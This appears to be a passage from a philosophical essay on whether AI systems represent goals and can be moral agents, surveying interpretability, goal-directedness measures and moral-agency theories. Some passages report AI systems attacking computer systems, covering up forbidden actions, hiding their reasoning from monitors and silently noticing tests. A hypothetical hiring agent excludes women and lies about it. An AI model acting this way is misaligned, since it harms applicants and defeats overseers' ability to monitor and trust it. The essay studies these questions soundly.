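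Language models sometimes represent a word they have not yet written and use it to choose the words that lead up to it, but a model's ability to rhyme does not show that it does this. The models studied are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and they suggest that training may encourage planning more when a model's earlier outputs affect how well it does later.

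### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

Instead of looking inside a system, one can ask what it must contain in order to do what it does. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. Its laws do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
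- The agent accepts goals that consist of a series of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, up to some maximum number of steps.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

An observer can use such an agent's choices alone to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

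The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose that pressing a button opens a vent with probability 0.7, which the observer does not know. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times. The agent can succeed by opening the vent either more than *r* times or at most *r* times, but it must commit to one of these at the start by switching on a red or a blue lamp. The chance of opening the vent more than six times is 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7. From this change in choice, the observer can tell that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses narrow the range.

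Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices need not reveal how likely its actions are to work if the agent can handle only goals with a single immediate step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best.

The theorem gives a good reason to expect knowledge of consequences in any system that succeeds at many long tasks, but it does not show that the system represents a goal. A model of the vent has the direction of fit of a belief, and it is as useful for shutting the vent as for opening it. In the proof, the observer supplies the goals. The claim that the system "contains" a model is also weaker than it sounds, because a value that an observer can work out from behaviour, like the heater's set point, need not be an inner state that guides that behaviour.

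But unlike a heater, the theorem's agent has to do well at whichever goal it receives, including opposite ones. Something inside it must therefore vary with the goal, or it would do the same thing whatever the goal. This argument does not apply to a system that pursues only one end, like the Sokoban player.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether an agent's model of the world can be separated from its goal. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Someone walking to a park who cares only about getting there can treat all routes as the same. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass the café. On this view, what an agent leaves out of its model reflects what it wants. That is plausible for a creature with a few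 needs, but an agent that must be ready for almost any goal can leave out much less, so its model would reveal little about its current goal. Their definition also shows that a represented end need not be a single state, since a walker may prefer whatever makes a pleasant walk most likely.

### Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure how goal-directed a system is by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. This makes Dennett's view of goals quantitative. They state the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and allow for some randomness in how the system pursues it.

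In the simplest case, a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on one side. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each side a probability of one half. The score is the average improvement over this guess, which we can measure in bits:

| How often the mouse takes the side with cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
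| There is no cheese on either side | 0, whatever the mouse does |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) bases an objection on the last row. If a maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another for getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. This is the same problem as Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. A defender of the measure can answer as Braithwaite would, by testing the mouse in mazes that do contain cheese, but as before, that answer does not cover the alchemist.

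A second measure, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They test a language model on the parts of a task, estimate from the results how well it could do on the whole task, and compare that estimate with how well it actually does. Suppose that random choices would earn 10 points on a task, that a model's abilities should earn it 90, and that it earns 58. It has made (58 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 60 per cent, of the improvement it was capable of. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not make full use of their abilities, and that encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This measure is fairer to a weak system, but it measures how far the system pursues a goal that the researchers take as given.

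Rajcic and Søgaard think the main difficulty is choosing which goal to attribute to a system. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or something to eat later, and its path may be the same in each case. A second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be misleading its rival, and working out what each expects of the other quickly becomes too complicated to compute. They conclude that goal-directedness scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

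This conclusion goes too far. An experimenter could answer many of the questions they raise. One could replace the cheese with a different piece or with bread, or make cheese unpleasant to the mouse, and see whether the mouse still comes. Colwill and Rescorla did much the same with rats and two foods. Each test excludes some alternatives, though no series of tests will exclude them all.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But the experiment shows only that separately trained networks do not share an obvious code for their tasks. Bush and colleagues read the activity of a single network while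 it was playing, where a plan is much easier to find. The small networks were also classifiers themselves, so if Butlin is right about AlexNet, they had no goals to encode.

Their better argument uses recordings from mice. Cells in a mouse's brain can track how far it has got through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mouse need not represent the goal itself. That may be so if the cells only mark a position in a familiar sequence. But if their activity matters to the mouse because it stands for being nearly at the water, it represents an end, in terms of how much of the task remains.

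Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not determine what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent chooses according to a model of the world, and derive bounds on what its past choices can predict about its behaviour in a new environment. These bounds are often wide. For example, suppose that a robot has always found the charger under a blue lamp. It may head for the lamp because it believes the lamp marks the charger, or because it believes the lamp itself charges it. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far, but they lead to different choices if someone moves the lamp away from the charger and tells the robot so. An observer who is unsure what an agent believes will often be unsure what it wants as well, as with the two thermostats that heat a room identically.

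One way around the problem is to build systems whose workings are known and compare what they do. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues did this in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023). They started from an experiment in which brain cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong, receiving unpredictable stimulation whenever they missed the ball. They distinguish three kinds of simulated agent. A reactive agent responds to what it senses. A "sentient" agent (the term does not imply feelings here) chooses by predicting what it would sense after each possible action. An intentional agent also has a particular end state specified within it and works backwards from that state. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, it finds the arrangements one move from the goal, then those two moves away, and so on, and keeps to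 moves that lead through these arrangements to the goal.

The agents that worked backwards from an end solved such problems quickly and efficiently. The middle kind of agent is the most interesting for the representational requirement, because it can play Pong well by predicting and avoiding unpleasant surprises, without representing any final state. Even if its returning the ball counts as goal-directed, this is not a counterexample, because the agent still selects its actions by comparing predicted futures and favouring some over others. Like someone out for a stroll who steps around puddles, it has no destination but still represents small-scale ends.

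### Goals given in a prompt

People usually give a language model its goal in words. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) says that agents built on such models can now read instructions, use software tools, revise their plans, check their progress against a goal, and continue until they judge the task complete. Their tasks include AI research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly helping to build their successors.

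Suppose someone tells an AI agent to air a meeting room before nine. The agent finds that the window's motor has jammed, turns on the ventilation instead, and, when that fails too, messages the caretaker. The argument from changing means supports a represented end here as much as it does in a person. The agent can consult the end in its prompt at every step, but that doesn't show that the end is represented only there. Anscombe's shopper also has his end written on a list, which guides him only because he reads it, and while he is reading "butter" something in him stands for butter.

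Anthropic's researchers have some evidence, from a very simple task, that the prompt works through its meaning rather than its particular wording. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. The edit had to be about six times as strong as the normal activity. Still, three sentences with almost no words in common worked through largely the same internal states, and those states corresponded to what the sentences asked for.

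A model can also represent an end without having it as a goal. To continue a story about an alchemist, it has to represent making gold, but it is not trying to make gold. For a related reason, Butlin did not count the basic language models of 2022 as agents. They had learned to predict the next word of existing texts, and their predictions did not affect the text they were given next, so they could not have learned to choose words for their consequences. He allowed that a chatbot would be an agent if it predicted how people would reply and chose its words accordingly. Developers have since trained some models, including DeepSeek-R1, largely by reward, so his reason does not apply to these models.

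The difference between the story and the meeting room lies in how the system uses the represented end. In the story, nothing that happens to the alchemist's lead counts as the model's failure. In the meeting room, the agent compares the state of the room with what the prompt describes and acts again if they differ. The representation then has an intention's direction of fit, and it is the agent's own in the sense that the requirement needs, because it is a state of the agent that guides what the agent does. It does not matter that somebody else chose the end. An employee who airs a room because her manager told her to is also acting for a goal. (Whether a goal that people gave to a machine belongs to it in some deeper sense is a further question.)

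Ferreira points out that most present agents still differ from her in that they start work when a request, a schedule or some other event triggers them, and seldom judge for themselves whether anything needs doing. Someone who notices stale air during a meeting and gets up to open the window has decided that it is time to act. An agent that waits for instructions has less initiative, but once it has started, this makes no difference to whether it represents its end.

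Prompts cannot explain every end a model might pursue. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. A model may hide what it has done as a means to the task in the prompt, or because training gave it an end that no prompt mentions. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out which. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

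Anthropic's researchers therefore increasingly try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that researchers were testing it but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and a belief about being tested is not a goal. Lindsey says that translating activity into text is proving practical, while a complete account of how a model works has been hard to achieve. He adds that monitors based on such tools are not yet reliable enough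 to be the main defence against misbehaviour. If a description mentioned a wish to hide something, researchers would still need to change the activity it describes and see whether the hiding stopped, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

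## Whether artificial systems can act morally

An AI agent that keeps trying different ways to air out a meeting room is plausibly acting for a goal. But acting for a goal does not make it a moral agent, which is a being that can answer for its actions and whose actions people can judge right or wrong. A dog that steals a sausage also acts for a goal, and few people think it does anything morally wrong.

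The main argument that machines cannot act morally, whether well or badly, runs as follows:

1. Whether an act is morally right or wrong depends on what the agent intended.
2. To intend something, an agent must represent an end as its own.
3. Machines do not represent ends as their own.
4. So nothing a machine does is morally right or wrong.

The argument depends on the words "as its own", because it is false that machines represent no ends at all. Some networks represent the outcomes they go on to produce. A defender has to claim that these ends belong to somebody else. Even if the argument succeeds, people can still be blamed for building or using a harmful machine.

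### Judging acts without intentions

Two nurses open the window beside a patient's bed on a winter night. One wants to give him fresh air, and the other wants to make him ill. They make the same movement, but only the second does something terrible, because their intentions differ.

The premise about intention is still too strong. A third nurse opens the window for ten minutes and forgets to close it. She did not intend to chill the patient, but she is to blame if he falls ill, because she could have taken care and did not. A gust that blew the window open could not have been careless. The premise should therefore be that only a being that can form intentions can act rightly or wrongly. The argument works just as well with this version, because a machine with no ends of its own would have no intentions at all.

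Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject even the weaker version. They argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Something is an agent if it meets three conditions, and a moral agent if it can also do good or evil. The conditions are easy to try out on devices that heat a room:

| Condition | What it means | Plain thermostat | Controller that learns how fast the room warms |
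|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | It changes state in response to a stimulus | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | It can change state without a stimulus | No | Yes, when its own clock tells it to start heating |
| Adaptability | It can change the rules by which it changes state | No | Yes, when it revises its record of how fast the room warms |

Whether something meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The controller adapts at the level of a family that sees only when the heating comes on. An engineer who reads its code sees a fixed rule that updates a stored number, so at that level the controller does not adapt.

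Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If a controller heats a nursery and the threshold is 16 degrees, it is good as long as it never lets the room fall below 16, and evil once it does. They accept that their view greatly enlarges the class of moral agents, which also includes animals and organisations.

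The view has an advantage when a large system causes harm that no single person intended. We can say that the outcome was bad, and try to prevent it, without first looking for someone to blame. But the three conditions count too many things as agents. A person's immune system responds to infections, changes state without outside prompting and alters its responses as it learns to recognise new germs. It can also help or harm the person. On this view, someone with an autoimmune disease seems to have a morally evil agent inside her, when we only want to say that she is ill.

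Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, reply that moral agency is an empty concept without responsibility. When one person wrongs another, the victim can demand an explanation, an apology or compensation. Nobody can demand these of the heating controller, so calling it evil adds nothing to saying that it let the nursery get cold. Fritz and colleagues would keep the term "moral agent" for human beings and describe separately what computers contribute to an outcome.

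This dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. Philosophers have used the term for beings that have obligations, beings that deserve praise and blame, and beings that handle moral matters competently, and these need not be the same beings. Still, Fritz and colleagues have the better case. We can already call what a machine does "harmful" or "unsafe" without suggesting that the machine has taken over the blame from the people who made it.

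### Designers, users and artefacts

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes a position between these two. According to Johnson, computers are part of the moral world because people make them to behave in certain ways, but they are not moral agents. Johnson sets out five conditions that philosophers usually place on action:

- The agent has beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
- The agent's body does something.
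- The agent's inner state causes this movement and directs it at some state of the world.
- The movement has an effect.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers meet all the conditions for moral action except the one about beliefs, desires and intending. A program's inner states cause changes on a screen or in another machine, and those changes can hurt people. But its states are not mental states, and even if they were, the program would still lack an intending to act, which is where Johnson thinks freedom enters. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both may have a gun within reach, yet only John shoots her. Johnson explains the difference by saying that John freely formed an intention to shoot.

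Some computer systems are unpredictable, and their defenders have suggested that this gives the systems a kind of freedom. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like a person's. This is fair, but it does not support Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that the two are alike. Many philosophers also deny that freedom has anything to do with unpredictability. They think a person is free if he would have acted differently had he seen good reason to, and a machine might satisfy that condition.

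Johnson is more convincing about how people and artefacts combine. A soldier buries a landmine during a war, and years later a child steps on it and dies. The soldier and the mine's designer never intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the field contained a device that explodes under a person's weight. Johnson says the mine has "intentionality", meaning its designer made it to respond to a certain input in a certain way. This is closer to a function than to a goal. The designer, artefact and user act together, and we can examine any of the three, but only the designer and user have intentions.

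Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns which methods work best on which machines, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson holds that this does not change the analysis, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". People who release a program they cannot predict are responsible for the risk they take.

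Johnson's answer partly addresses a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes to Andreas Matthias. In 2004 Matthias argued that the less people can control what a machine does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Johnson's answer covers the worm, whose maker meant harm from the start. It is less helpful when careful people build something useful and it does damage nobody could have foreseen. In that case no one may be to blame, as with many accidents, but that would not make the machine guilty.

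### Borrowed purposes

The idea that a machine's ends belong to somebody else is older than computers. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas wrote that things without knowledge move towards an end only if a being with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. Hitting the target is the archer's end, not the arrow's. Aquinas was arguing for the existence of God, and he thought that everything in nature that lacks intelligence is directed in this way.

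Hans Jonas made a similar objection to cybernetics in 1953. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. Unlike an arrow, a target-seeking torpedo steers itself, but in his view it still only serves the purpose of the people who launch it. Jonas thought living things have purposes because they have needs. An animal has to keep finding food to go on existing, so it matters to the animal whether it succeeds, whereas nothing is at stake for a torpedo.

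In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa applies the point about borrowed purposes to programs that learn. One example is software that monitors a person's mental health and, when the signs are unclear, assumes that the risk of self-harm is high and suggests a helpline. The software may have learned for itself which signs to look for, but this caution makes sense only because its designers want people to seek help. Popa accepts that such a system can be an agent in a minimal sense and can set its own goals, but holds that these are sub-goals that serve the goals its designers gave it. Responsibility therefore stays with the designers, and perhaps with the doctors who judged the software suitable for a patient. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025)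 also deny that current AI systems are genuine agents, because these systems work within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed in advance.

One reply is that learning can give a system ends of its own. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung follows Dretske in holding that a designer controls much of a system's behaviour if that behaviour is built in, and less as the system learns more from its surroundings. A cat is highly autonomous in this sense because it acquires new preferences during its life. Butlin's view that a history of reward can give a system goals also supports this reply.

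Learning can also give a system an end that nobody wanted it to have. The robot that has always found its charger under a blue lamp may have learned to seek the lamp itself. If the lamp were moved to another room, the robot would follow it and run out of power. Going to the lamp is not a sub-goal of anything its engineers or anyone else wanted, so if the robot has an end here at all, it did not borrow it. Popa's claim may be true of most systems that work as intended, but it fails for those that have learned the wrong thing, and these are the systems whose behaviour people most want to blame on someone.

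The other reply is that people's goals also have outside origins. Natural selection gave us hunger, and a woman may have become a doctor because her parents raised her to want it. Popa distinguishes the goals of living things, which come from nature and nurture, from those that come from designers. But nurture can involve a great deal of design. The woman's parents chose a goal for her and spent years shaping her to pursue it, yet medicine may still be her own ambition.

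A person's goal of a career in medicine is probably her own because she can ask whether it is worth the long hours, compare it with other things she cares about, and give it up. An article on AIhub notes that people use the word "autonomous" in two incompatible ways. Computer scientists apply it to a system that can carry out operations without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers who follow Kant apply it to a being that governs itself by principles it accepts. A robot that follows a lamp is autonomous only in the first sense, because it cannot ask whether the lamp is worth following, even though nobody gave it that goal.

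If owning an end means being able to question it, where the end came from does not settle whose it is. A machine could receive an end from its designers and make it its own by weighing it against other things and keeping it. Language models already refuse some of the tasks that users give them. Training produced these refusals, but that does not show that they are not the model's own, since upbringing produced the doctor's standards too. A critic would do better to ask how far the refusals depend on the model's weighing of reasons, and how far they are a trained response to certain kinds of request.

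Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that designed systems generally cannot be responsible for what they do because they are not autonomous, although some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. A machine could give excellent moral answers by deferring to what people judge to be right, but then it would resemble someone who does the right thing only because a friend told her to. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to get a machine with moral views of its own is to let it evolve, as human beings did.

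### Two evolved networks

Somebody has to decide which machines survive, so evolution by itself does not settle whose ends a machine has. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Albantakis studies simulated creatures, or animats, that evolved in a world where the experimenter chose the one rule, which is that a creature has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones by moving left or right. Each creature has two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements that can be on or off. At first none of these are connected. The creatures that do best have the most descendants, with random mutations. Albantakis ran the experiment 50 times for 60,000 generations each, and perfect players evolved in 13 runs.

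The essay compares two of these players. In one, signals pass in one direction, from the sensors through the middle elements to the motors, while in the other the two middle elements also affect each other. Both catch every small block and avoid every large one, so an observer could say that either is trying to catch the small ones. Albantakis argues that only the second could have goals that mean anything to the creature itself.

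This is because a goal must belong to something, and the first network contains nothing it could belong to. To decide where one thing ends and another begins, Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which assigns a system a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's parts constrain one another, beyond the effects of outside influences. To calculate it, one divides the system in the way that loses the least information and measures the loss. In a network where signals pass only one way, at least one part receives nothing from the rest, so Φ is zero and any boundary we draw around some of its elements is our own choice. The two elements that affect each other have a Φ above zero and form a single thing with its own boundary.

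There is some truth in the idea that a goal can be a system's own only if there is a system to own it. A crowd that drifts towards an exit may have no goal beyond those of the people in it. But feedback between two switches would be enough to create such an owner, and Albantakis grants that this tiny "brain" could at best register something like "probably this way, not that way". Integration would therefore be only a small part of what owning a goal takes, and it is doubtful whether it is necessary at all. As Albantakis points out, a large enough network with one-way connections could in principle do any task that an integrated one can. If such a network could give reasons for its choices and change them when it heard better ones, it would be strange to excuse it from all blame because of how its parts were connected.

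In the original experiment, integration gave no clear advantage, since only 6 of the 13 perfect players had evolved feedback connections. When the blocks came in four sizes and the task required more memory, more integrated networks evolved. So systems that do complicated things with limited resources may tend to be integrated anyway.

### Moral agency without consciousness

Even if a machine could have ends of its own, many philosophers think it would lack the consciousness that moral action requires. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency is possible without it. Semler uses "consciousness" to mean experience, or there being something it is like to be in a certain state, such as pain. Semler goes through four abilities that a moral agent needs and argues that a being could have each of them without experience.

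The first is the ability to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs and desires need not involve any particular feeling. Someone packing her passport for Zurich can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and a teacher can want a marker to write on the board without craving it.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which is why toddlers act but are not moral agents. The hardest case for Semler is the concept of pain. A being that had never felt pain would not know what pain is like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. We already use the concept this way when we think about the pain of others.

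The agent must also respond to moral reasons. Semler's example is Aleks, who can take a quick path home and injure a bystander on the way, or take a slower path. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, treat this as a reason against the quick path, and choose accordingly. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different. Feelings often help people do all of this, but they can also mislead, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

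Finally, a moral agent needs to understand why things are right or wrong, not just follow rules. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about a similar case. These are reasoning abilities, and none seems to depend on experience.

Carissa Véliz defends the opposite view in a 2021 article, quoted by Semler, that calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that because algorithms cannot feel, they are neither autonomous nor responsive to reasons. In Véliz's view, an agent has to "feel the pull" of a moral reason, and we are moved to act by imagining the pleasure or pain an action might cause. A moral agent needs only some sense of what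 pleasure and pain are like, even if it has not felt every kind of pain.

Semler replies that we often understand a wrong without having felt anything like it. People who have never been refugees can see why it matters that others are. We think it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. These examples weaken the claim that we understand others by extending our own experience to them. But the people who understand in these examples have all felt some pain, so the examples do not count against Véliz's claim that a being must have felt something. Semler acknowledges this, and accepts that the case for moral understanding without any experience is partly speculative, since no being with such understanding exists.

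Semler's answer on motivation is more successful. A being without feelings could still want others to be well off and act on that want. It might be less selfish than we are, because it would get no pleasure from having its own way. Véliz has to explain why such a want does not count as caring about others. The obvious explanation, that caring involves feeling, assumes what Véliz needs to prove.

The main disagreement is probably about what responsibility is. Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, knows that it did wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim. If responsibility is the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons, the zombie is responsible. Other philosophers, among them P. F. Strawson, connect responsibility with feelings such as resentment and guilt. On their view, something is missing from the zombie's apology because the zombie cannot feel sorry. Semler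 admits that people who hold such a theory have no reason to give it up.

Gudmunsen considers another argument against requiring consciousness for moral agency. It holds that people are good at telling which beings are moral agents but do not know which are conscious, especially outside our own species, so they cannot be identifying moral agents by their consciousness. This argument is weaker than Semler's because we have had practice only with human beings and animals, and we take all the creatures we recognise as moral agents to be conscious. We may be relying on that assumption without noticing.

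### Whether machines act for reasons

Semler's argument depends on the claim that a being without consciousness can act for reasons. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which she does it. If I miss a lecture because I overslept, my oversleeping is the reason why I missed it, but not a reason for which I missed it. If I see a doctor because I keep oversleeping, then oversleeping is a reason for which I go. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and we can find them in its program and surroundings. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its action.

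Butlin has argued that a model-based learner already acts for reasons. Because it chooses by predicting outcomes, it acts on facts that count in favour of its choice, given its goals. Dung thinks this shows only that the learner is goal-directed. Parts of the human brain make similar calculations to control arm movements, and a person can neither reflect on these calculations nor reject them. A person's reason has to be a reason for her, not just for some mechanism inside her. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons, approving some and rejecting others. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to act for reasons.

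Dung's proposal sets a suitable standard for moral agency, even if it is too demanding for action in general. A dog can act for a goal without assessing its reasons, which is a large part of why we do not hold it responsible for what it does. The proposal also fits the doctor who can reconsider her ambition. An end or a reason belongs to an agent because the agent can examine it, so this ability may be enough to answer both the objection about borrowed purposes and Sandis's question.

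Some current systems behave as if they could act for reasons. A language model can list considerations for and against a plan and label some of them persuasive. However, it might produce the list after something else has already determined its choice, as people sometimes do. To find out whether it acts on these considerations, one would have to change them and see whether its choice changes too.

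### A hiring program

A company trains a program on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to choose whom to interview. Managers in those years rarely hired women, so the program has learned to mark down applications that mention a women's sports team or a women's college. When 200 men and 200 equally qualified women apply, the program selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Nobody at the company wanted this result or checked for it.

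The women have suffered an injustice, even though no one intended it. So Floridi and Sanders are right that we can judge an outcome without knowing what anyone had in mind. But it does not follow that the program wronged the women. The company wronged them, as the forgetful nurse wronged her patient, because it had a duty to check and could have done so.

| View | What the program is | Who has acted wrongly |
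|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | An evil agent, if it meets their three conditions and the threshold is, say, that women's chances must be at least four-fifths of men's | The program, though it is not responsible |
| Fritz and colleagues | A cause of harm, but not an agent | The people who built it and used it |
| Johnson | Part of an action that it performs together with its designers and users | The designers and users, since only they intend anything |
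| Popa | An agent at most in a minimal sense, working for goals that people set | The designers, and the managers who approved its use |
| Semler | Not a moral agent, because it cannot recognise or understand a moral reason | The people involved |
| Véliz | A moral zombie | The people involved |

Even Floridi and Sanders may have to conclude that this program is not a moral agent. If it stopped learning when its training ended, and does nothing until an application arrives, it is neither adaptable nor autonomous, judged by what a recruiter can observe. By their criteria, it would become an agent if the company let it retrain itself every night on the latest decisions. Retraining could make its bias worse, but it is hard to believe that it would turn a faulty tool into a wrongdoer.

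The program also has no goal of rejecting women, and perhaps no goal at all. It scores applications much as an image classifier labels photographs, and it does not produce the scores in order to bring about anything it represents. So the conclusion of the argument against machine moral agency is correct here, but for a simpler reason than that the program's purposes are borrowed.

A more capable system makes the views harder to apply. Suppose the company tells an AI agent to fill ten posts by Friday. The agent notices that one manager approves shortlists faster when they contain fewer women, and it starts leaving women out. When a colleague asks about one of them, it falsely says that she lacked experience. This agent has chosen a means to an end, and it leaves women out on purpose, which the scoring program never did. Johnson and Popa would still trace its behaviour to the people who set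 it to work. They would be right that those people are answerable for what happens, but nobody told the agent to leave women out or to lie about it.

By Semler's standard, the agent has done wrong only if it can treat unfairness as a reason. To test this, the company could tell the agent in one trial that the manager no longer minds who is on the list, and in another that leaving women out is unfair, with no suggestion that anyone will check. It could then give the agent a similar case involving older applicants and see whether it applies the same objection without a reminder. An agent that changes course only when someone is likely to find out is responding to the risk of discovery. If it changed course because the practice was unfair, and could explain why the older applicants had the same complaint, there would be a good case for holding it responsible when it ignored that reason. Véliz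 would still say that it had done nothing wrong unless it could also feel pleasure or pain.
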